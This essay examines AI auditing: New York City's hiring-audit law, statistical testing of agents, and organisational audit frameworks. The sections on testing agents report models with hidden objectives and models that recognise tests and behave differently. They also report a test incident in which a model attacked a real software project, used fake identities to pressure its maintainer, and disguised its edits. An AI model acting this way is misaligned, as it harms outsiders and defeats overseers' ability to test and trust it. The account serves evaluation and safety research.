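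These figures do not show that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have hidden the report where a determined student couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't, "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers of graduates, so it is weak evidence about supermarkets or warehouses.

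The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.80. Employers may be withholding unfavorable audits, so the low count doesn't establish that most hiring tools are fair. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups before the students started looking.

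Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer may therefore choose to risk a fine, which the city may never impose, rather than publish a bad ratio that potential claimants could use as evidence.

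Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection, which took hundreds of hours of searching because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80, always for a racial or combined group and never for sex alone. An audit may contain twenty ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this result contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to.

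Some of the reports were almost useless. About 16% used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results gave no information about the hiring tool. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and the large consulting firms were not doing these audits at the time, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry. Most participants liked the aim of the law but thought it worked poorly. They disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise a client on fixing the problems. Some early audits had been done in-house because another department was considered independent enough, although the final rule excludes the employer's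 own employees. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that helped to run the study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. To test the complaint system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

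The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department could ask the city's technology office for help but had rarely done so. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and all had published something, so the review can't show how many employers ignore the law altogether.

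The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That is a serious gap, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that an employer has used a covered tool. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits. Both DCI and a law firm like DLA Piper would gain from stricter enforcement.

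### The case for a narrow rule

One argument for the law is that it specifies what to calculate. A city inspector can check an impact ratio with simple arithmetic, and a small employer can find out in advance what the audit will involve. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to perform the required tests, which would have been impossible if the law had only told employers to be fair. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that a compulsory standard measure was important, provided it suited the purpose. The standard also helps the law's critics, since Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because nearly all of them reported the same ratios.

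There is also some evidence that the law changes behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and an auditor said that clients had started discussing responsible AI because they had to produce a report. Another auditor called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. These are anecdotes, and nobody has shown that the law has reduced discrimination.

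Most of the failures described above happened before anyone calculated a ratio. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, auditors worked with incomplete or pooled data, and the city rarely checked. Critics fairly object that a precise calculation can lend authority to a poor audit, but a broader and vaguer standard would leave even more to the discretion of employers and auditors. The better remedies keep the calculation and tighten the rules around it. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues want a public register of audits, results at realistic cut-offs, and ranges that allow for missing data. Groves and colleagues suggest placing duties on vendors as well.

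It is harder to decide whether the law should set a minimum impact ratio. Wright and colleagues suggest that a minimum would help, even if the number were arbitrary. Illinois has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, without relying on a published ratio to expose them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). New York's present law gives employers little reason to fix a biased tool, and a minimum of 0.80 would give them one. But with 600 applicants, the supermarket chain could pass or fail by a margin of two people. And as long as employers decide whether the law covers their tools, those with the worst ratios would have the most to gain from deciding that it doesn't.

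## Testing a general-purpose model or agent

New York's hiring law specifies which ratios an auditor must calculate, but nobody has prescribed a calculation for a general-purpose model, which might be used to draft a will, repair a payroll program or explain a chemical reaction. Auditors can't test everything such a model does, so they have to pick particular harms and test for those. Agents are even harder to test because they can act through software as well as answer questions, so they can cause harm during the test.

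### From a harm to a set of tests

Suppose a firm sells an office agent that reads its users' email, manages their files and pays their invoices (the example and its figures are invented). The auditor could first test whether a stranger can get the agent to pay a false invoice just by emailing it, with a threshold of one success in 10,000 attempts. A second harm might be that criminals use the underlying model to break into small companies' networks. The threshold for that could be the model getting into any one of 20 practice networks without human help.

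The network test measures what the model can do, and the invoice test measures what the agent will do when it gets the chance. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws this distinction in *Investigating models for misalignment*. The auditor wants the model to try as hard as possible in the first kind of test and to behave as it would in ordinary use in the second.

For the invoice test, the auditor needs many different false invoices and some genuine ones, because otherwise an agent that never paid anyone would pass. The wording of the test also matters. UK AISI used human-written questions to ask 17 text models whether they were human or AI. Depending on the model, between 8% and 92% of answers said they were AI. But the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the responses and the choice of model only 10–18%, so an auditor who asked every model the same single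 question would have mostly measured the effect of its phrasing.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. For the network test, the auditor would give the model hacking tools, clear instructions, plenty of time and several attempts, and ask the developer to switch off any filters that block hacking. Otherwise, the model might score low only because the auditor set the test up badly.

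The result of a test can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If the model breaks into a network on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, a criminal who makes 20 attempts has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor who made only one attempt would probably report that the model failed.

An auditor can use elicitation to show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more, because someone may later find better instructions or tools. Reporting how many attempts the model had, with which tools and at what cost, helps readers judge how much further a determined attacker might get.

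### Red-teaming and scoring

Red-teamers look for weaknesses that the prepared tests miss. One might find that the agent is more likely to pay when an email appears to come from the tax office. The auditor would then write a few hundred different emails of this kind and run them as a new test to measure how often the trick works.

The auditor should score the invoice test from the bank records, because the agent could report that it refused an invoice it had actually paid. Written answers are harder to score. Having experts grade them is slow and expensive, so auditors often use another language model instead. A person should then re-grade a sample by hand, including answers the model passed, because any failures it missed will be among those.

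### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent receives 300 false invoices and pays none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

In other words, an agent that failed 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. If it faced a million such situations a day, the result would be compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. It would also be compatible with none. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials:

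| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Most failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The auditor's threshold was one failure in 10,000, so the auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials, not 300. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound for 300 apparently clean trials rises to about 1.25%.

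These calculations assume that the trials are independent. An auditor might write ten emails and make 30 slightly different versions of each. If the agent treats all versions of an email alike, the auditor has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Test results also depend on the trials resembling real use, which is usually the bigger problem. Suppose 2% of the false invoices an agent receives are scanned images, and it wrongly pays a fifth of those, but the auditor tested only typed invoices. At a million false invoices a day, the agent would pay 4,000 scanned ones, and testing more typed invoices would not reveal the problem. Criminals make matters worse because they don't send a random sample. Once somebody finds the one email in 100,000 that works, they can send it to every customer.

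Even a good result soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. The office agent's findings would lapse if it switched to a new model or was allowed to make larger payments.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Some faults are too rare or peculiar for random trials to find, so auditors have to search for them deliberately. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such a fault. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use during training, and to conceal this. One supposed flaw was that the scorer gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong.

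Four teams then had limited time to investigate the model without knowing how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

This fits the argument for white-box access, but four teams are a small sample, and the experiment can't separate the value of having the weights from the value of having the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't, and has to decide when to stop looking.

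### AI agents as auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and built more models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

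With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write the openings of many texts, had the audited model continue them, and showed the agent the results. For the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent white-box tools, which helped with some models but never as much as the best black-box tools. The agent often received useful evidence and did little with it. In one case, a tool pointed directly to competitive programming problems, where the model cheated, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a small agent can use white-box access than of how valuable that access is, and newer models may well do better.

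The planted behaviours came from brief extra training, so they may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during ordinary training. The score is also generous, because the agent gets ten guesses and isn't penalised if nine are wrong. A company would soon stop listening to a real auditor who reported nine faults its model didn't have.

False alarms are a serious problem for AI auditors. In *RSI Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared original models with versions that had received extra training, and looked for signs that somebody had planted something in the new versions. It flagged 36% of the harmless ones. Suppose an auditor used it to check 100 models, five of which had a hidden objective. At the same rate, it would flag about 34 of the 95 harmless models. Even if it also flagged all five with a hidden objective, 34 of its 39 flags would be false alarms.

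AI auditors can also read the logs of what agents did. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the rule for raising a flag. A rule that let small suspicions add up produced eight extra detections and one false alarm on one set of logs, but two detections and five false alarms on another. The provider's safety filter also sometimes refused to process logs with harmful content. One version of the auditor made 59 detections, 14 of which were based only on such a refusal.

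At these rates, an AI auditor is useful for deciding which models or logs a person should examine first, but its failure to find a problem is poor evidence that a model has none.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during it, and then even a large number of trials without bad behaviour would provide little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

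In 2025 researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, leading models could tell the two apart almost as well as people, though they suspected tests too often. That autumn, Fortune (2025) reported, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected during a test of political flattery, telling the testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The testers admitted the test was somewhat clumsy.

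Better writing would fix a clumsy test, but a model can also recognize a test from its surroundings. UK AISI put a coding agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, and asked it to find out where it was. Almost all outside network access was blocked, but the agent still identified the institute and worked out the full name of the person running it.

Transluce's August 2026 study, *User awareness in frontier models*, examined a related clue, the user's identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues invented accounts for 280 people: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. They gave Claude models the same tasks under each name. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate whether they could solve a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to borderline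 requests.

With the famous AI figures, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had predicted, and they graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These differences were small, but individual names had larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered that confidence by 5.0 points and made the models 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The models were 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI. The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, and 22 became less confident.

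The study doesn't show that the models thought they were being tested, since they may only have learned associations with these names. Its findings on the models' written reasoning are more troubling for auditors. In the comparison across model families, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3% but still behaved differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of recognition will therefore find fewer in many newer models, whether or not those models still recognize the user.

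UK AISI has seen a similar trend in its own tests. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Whether to sample real use instead

Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who criticised the plan to embed evaluators, concludes that nobody can rely on test environments alone. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need "to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced by sampling random conversations for people to review, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

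Sampling has a big advantage because the cases come from real use. The office agent's auditor could draw 3,000 of last month's payments at random and check each with the customer. The sample would include scanned invoices in roughly the proportion the agent handled them, and the agent would have had no special reason to suspect an audit. If all 3,000 were proper, the upper bound of 0.1% would apply to all of last month's payments, which is more than the auditor could claim from a test with invented emails.

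But the auditor could take this sample only after customers had used the agent for a month. A sample also can't contain an attack that no criminal has tried yet, or show how the next model will behave with permissions that this one lacks. Sampling is also nearly useless for finding very rare harms. If one conversation in ten million helps somebody make a weapon, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including one.

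The better choice depends on the harm. For fairly common mistakes that customers can correct, such as paying an invoice twice, Chiodo's method is probably more reliable than any test. Steinhardt's objection is decisive for harms that must not happen even once, because sampling would find them too late. Auditors have to test for those harms before release, even if some models notice they are being tested. A developer can narrow the gap between the two methods by first releasing a model to a few hundred customers and sampling their use, or by replaying old conversations through the new model with the customers' permission.

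### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 a UK AISI test caused the kind of incident that such tests are meant to predict. The institute was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. To elicit the models' full ability, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, according to its *Incident Report*.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and took actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, an invitation-only model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

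In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

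The incident also spoiled the test as a measurement, because some runs were no longer independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going outside it, but agents overstepped in correctly configured runs too. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters.

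### Safeguards for the next test

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. By 1 October it had made them and could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- Testers must justify any internet access, and tighter controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring software watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
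- The institute designs each test on the assumption that the model may overstep, and checks that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

For the office agent, this would mean a fake bank, fake suppliers and a mail server that can't send external mail. The auditor should also try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before running the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it by mistake. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories, has also disclosed that it unintentionally left internet access open in a few of its tests.

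It is also worth searching old logs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set of tests it had missed, which also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and Claude to review those. It found no other case as serious. iTnews reports that UK AISI scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts.

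The drawback of sealing the sandbox is that a simulated internet gives the model more clues that it is in a test. UK AISI had this problem when it investigated the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six models. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 never tried.

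Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The later Anthropic models raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of their behaviour far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's results are uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It attacked anyway in about a third of those runs, although its instructions put the targets out of bounds even in a simulation.

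The researchers also replayed the original incident, with software simulating the outside world. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When they let it continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who only asked Mythos 5 what it would be wrong to do would have missed this behavior.

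## Auditing an organisation's procedures and controls

UK AISI's accident had as much to do with the institute's procedures as with the models. More tests of Mythos 5 would not have revealed that nobody was watching the runs, but asking how the institute supervised its tests might have. Auditors of organisations ask such questions about controls, the steps people build into their work to prevent mistakes or catch them in time. Requiring a second signature on large payments is a control, and so is requiring a colleague to approve each new version of a model.

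### Testing one control from start to finish

Suppose Harrow, the firm that sells the hiring program, promises customers that "every model change is reviewed before release". A customer wants proof, so Harrow hires an auditor.

The auditor first lists what could go wrong at Harrow and picks the controls that matter most. The control on model changes is near the top, because a bad change could lower women's scores at every customer on the same night. The auditor then reads the policy and asks the engineers what they do in practice. The policy doesn't define "model change", and some engineers think the term means only retraining. The auditor and Harrow agree that it covers anything that can alter a score, including new software for reading PDFs.

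Next, an engineer shows the auditor one recent change on screen, from the first request to the release. A second data scientist had run the new version on old applications, compared its impact ratio with the previous version's and clicked "approve". The control could work if people followed it, so the auditor then tests whether they do.

The servers recorded 240 changes during the year, and the auditor picks 60 of them at random. Harrow also keeps a list of reviews, but a change that nobody reviewed wouldn't be on it, so a sample from that list would look perfect. For each of the 60 changes, the auditor looks for an approval by someone other than the author, dated before the release, with test results attached:

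| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Approved before release, with test results | 52 |
| Approved before release, without test results | 5 |
| No approval | 3 |

All three unapproved changes were urgent repairs at night, which Harrow allows the on-call engineer to release alone. The auditor looks up every urgent repair that year and finds that 11 out of 14 were never reviewed. The original sample had about a 4% chance of containing none of those 11. A clean sample would have been good evidence that Harrow reviewed most changes, but not that it reviewed every one.

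The night-time exception is a fault in the control's design, because changes go unreviewed even when everybody follows the procedure. The missing test results are a fault in its operation, because the reviewers skipped part of a sound procedure. Even a complete record may not show that the reviews were careful. If one reviewer approved nine changes in four minutes, the auditor should ask how, and perhaps have another data scientist repeat the reviews.

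The failure is less serious if another control would have caught a bad change. Harrow's software recalculates the impact ratio every night and sends an alert if it drops. This should limit the damage to about a day, but the alerts go to an employee who left in March. The auditor therefore classifies the failure as serious and gives a negative opinion on this control.

To find out whether the 11 repairs made the program less fair, the auditor would still have to score the same applications with the versions from before and after each repair. Accountants call this substantive testing, which means checking the results directly instead of relying on the controls. They need to do more of it when the controls are weaker.

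### What auditors said about their own work

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, report interviews from 2022 with 34 people in seven countries who carried out or coordinated AI ethics audits. They worked at 23 organisations, 18 of which audited other companies. Their audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit and took from a few weeks to a year or more.

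During planning, the auditors mostly dealt with technical staff, managers and specialists in risk or law, and rarely spoke to the public or to vulnerable groups. At Harrow, an auditor who talked only to engineers and not to applicants might never learn that the program misreads two-column CVs.

The auditors mainly identified risks and checked models, and spent less effort measuring or reducing the risks. Several also built models for clients, for instance to reduce bias, and outside auditors often hoped for further work that combined auditing with consulting. An auditor who returns to a client a year later could therefore be auditing a model they built themselves.

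Almost every audit ended in a technical report, nearly always for the client's own use. When Schiff and colleagues asked how the auditors measured success, many had no specific measure, and some said they hadn't thought about it. Others mentioned reduced bias, a finished report or a client that had acted on the recommendations. Poor records were a common obstacle. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," said one British auditor, who explained that an audit needs some AI governance to examine.

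Nearly all the interviewees served private companies, and the interviews took place before most of today's AI laws existed, so practice may have improved since. But the auditors had little reason to make their own work sound worse than it was, so their admissions are fairly credible.

### What AstraZeneca's auditors could not see

Researchers have rarely been able to watch an audit as it happens. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe following the drug company AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and underwent its 2021 audit against its own ethics principles. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The auditors came from a professional services firm that the researchers had agreed not to name. They used interviews and documents to review the company's overall governance and to examine selected projects in depth.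 They did not test any models, but the audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

AstraZeneca had promised to use robust and inclusive datasets. The auditors could ask how its developers had collected and cleaned the data for systems it had built itself, but neither they nor AstraZeneca could fully see the training data for suppliers' systems or how the suppliers had worked. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee answered "I don't know to be honest" and said that attempts to get access had failed. The auditors would have to ask the supplier, which they were not auditing.

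Mökander and Floridi warn that a company with strict rules for the systems it builds and loose rules for those it buys may end up outsourcing its riskiest projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the purchasing process. A customer also has the most bargaining power at that stage, because a supplier may agree to open its records to an auditor to win the contract but can refuse once it has signed.

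AstraZeneca also had no complete list of its AI systems. It gave staff examples of what its rules covered rather than a strict definition of AI. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into groups for a clinical trial, but not a statistical test in ordinary data analysis. This was practical for staff, but it meant the auditors depended on AstraZeneca's business units to choose the projects for close examination. A project that nobody had identified as AI could not be selected, which is the same problem as sampling Harrow's changes from the list of reviews.

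One employee complained that the auditors discussed only basic assumptions and paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less confidential data than inspecting code and can improve systems that the company hasn't built yet. Managers also started explaining the principles to their teams because they knew the audit was coming. But the researchers accept that an audit of this kind cannot verify what effects the AI systems have. They observed the audit but did not measure whether the systems behaved better afterwards. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate.

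### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

AstraZeneca's auditors used the company's own principles as criteria. Other auditors have to choose among outside frameworks. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis by Sewandono (2023), identified 14. AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm told Sewandono that they pieced their questions together from several frameworks and then struggled to decide which were relevant. Two of the best-known frameworks are an international standard that leads to a certificate and an American guide that offers no certification.

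ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures. The standard also lists specific controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Before awarding a certificate, an outside body (the kind that ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for) reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether people follow them. It returns every year for a smaller audit and does a fuller one every three years before renewing the certificate.

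The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of its risks.
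- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and deal with them.

Schiff and colleagues found signs that auditors were converging on this framework and the EU's AI Act. An auditor can turn the framework into a list of questions, but has to decide what counts as a good answer. For example, one item under "Measure" is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Harrow could meet this item by documenting an impact ratio of 0.70.

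A sound management system therefore doesn't prove that the product is safe. Harrow's managers could discuss the 0.70 ratio at their yearly review, record that no customer had complained and decide to accept the risk. A good certifier would question that decision, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio that Harrow must meet. A well-run company can also miss a fault that nobody yet knows how to test for. The organisation defines the scope of its management system, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the product.

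The certificate is still useful, because a company that logs its changes, tests each release and follows up complaints is more likely to notice a fault and will have records for the next auditor to examine. But the buyer also needs evidence from tests of the product to learn whether the faults are gone.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

Most audits of organisations stay private, but the largest platforms and search engines must publish reports of the yearly audits required by Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. These audits check whether a company complies with the Act, including how it handles reports of illegal posts, how its recommendation algorithms work and how it assesses "systemic risks" to society. ChatGPT's search function will now need yearly audits too.

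The big accounting firms do most of this work. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, then replaced it with the accounting firm BDO for the second round.

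For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or explains why it can't reach one. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if the service fails even one obligation. The results therefore look much worse when counted by overall opinion than by obligation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, published in late 2025, which is the latest with a full count. It found negative overall opinions for 19 of the 23 services, but only 6% of the opinions on single obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

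That fall is weak evidence that platforms are complying better with the law. The percentages appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Four of the platforms were being audited for the first time, and X no longer had the auditor that had criticised it. KPMG, which did the count, also sells these audits, although others can check its count against the published reports.

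The results for individual obligations are more revealing:

| What the platform must do | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report a post what it decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The obligation in the first row drew the most negative opinions in the whole round, and it is also one of the easiest to check. An auditor can look up whether a message went out, when, and whether it explained how to appeal. Judging whether a platform has done enough about risks to elections or public health is much harder, and on that question the auditors mostly gave a positive opinion and asked for better documentation. A low share of negative opinions may therefore partly reflect how vague the obligation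 is.

The reports also show that no auditor was willing to rely solely on a platform's controls over its recommendation algorithms. At the online retailer Zalando, the auditor never found the controls good enough to support an opinion without substantive testing.

### The dispute over vague criteria

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found the criteria used in the first round disappointing. In its report on Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the Digital Services Act and added the company's own definitions. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year. These definitions are useful for the public to know, but an auditor who accepts them without asking whether they are reasonable lets the company set the standard it is audited against. EY's contract with Facebook's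 owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

An audit's outcome can depend on which questions the auditor considers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when users had chosen this feed. The reports by EY, which audited both platforms, didn't treat that as a problem, probably because EY had not considered whether the Act requires the choice to last. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". People who hear that YouTube passed parts of an audit would probably assume that the auditor had judged its algorithms.

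Auditors have a reasonable defence for not interpreting the law themselves. Albert acknowledges that the duties on systemic risk are new and have no settled benchmarks, and KPMG wants further guidance on them. A firm that adopted its own strict reading could find a year later that the European Commission disagreed. Holznagel answers that an auditor can't assess compliance with a law without interpreting it, and that different readings would help settle what the law means, much as lower-court rulings do. Holznagel's argument is stronger, provided that auditors publish their interpretations so that the platform and the Commission can challenge them.

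The auditors' defence is weaker where the Commission is already investigating a platform. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, advises them in many cases to withhold a conclusion on the obligations under investigation, since the Commission may have evidence that they haven't seen. In the first round this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without conclusions on key duties about systemic risk. Readers therefore learn least about the matters where the Commission has the strongest suspicions. But an auditor could describe the evidence it did see and draw a conclusion from it, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these obligations.

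FTI ignored the advice when it audited X. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but didn't produce it. X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation among other reasons. Its next auditor, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group and withheld its conclusions on everything under investigation. Albert suspects that X chose a firm it could expect to stay silent, although companies may change auditors and some EU rules for other audits require them to do so to protect independence.

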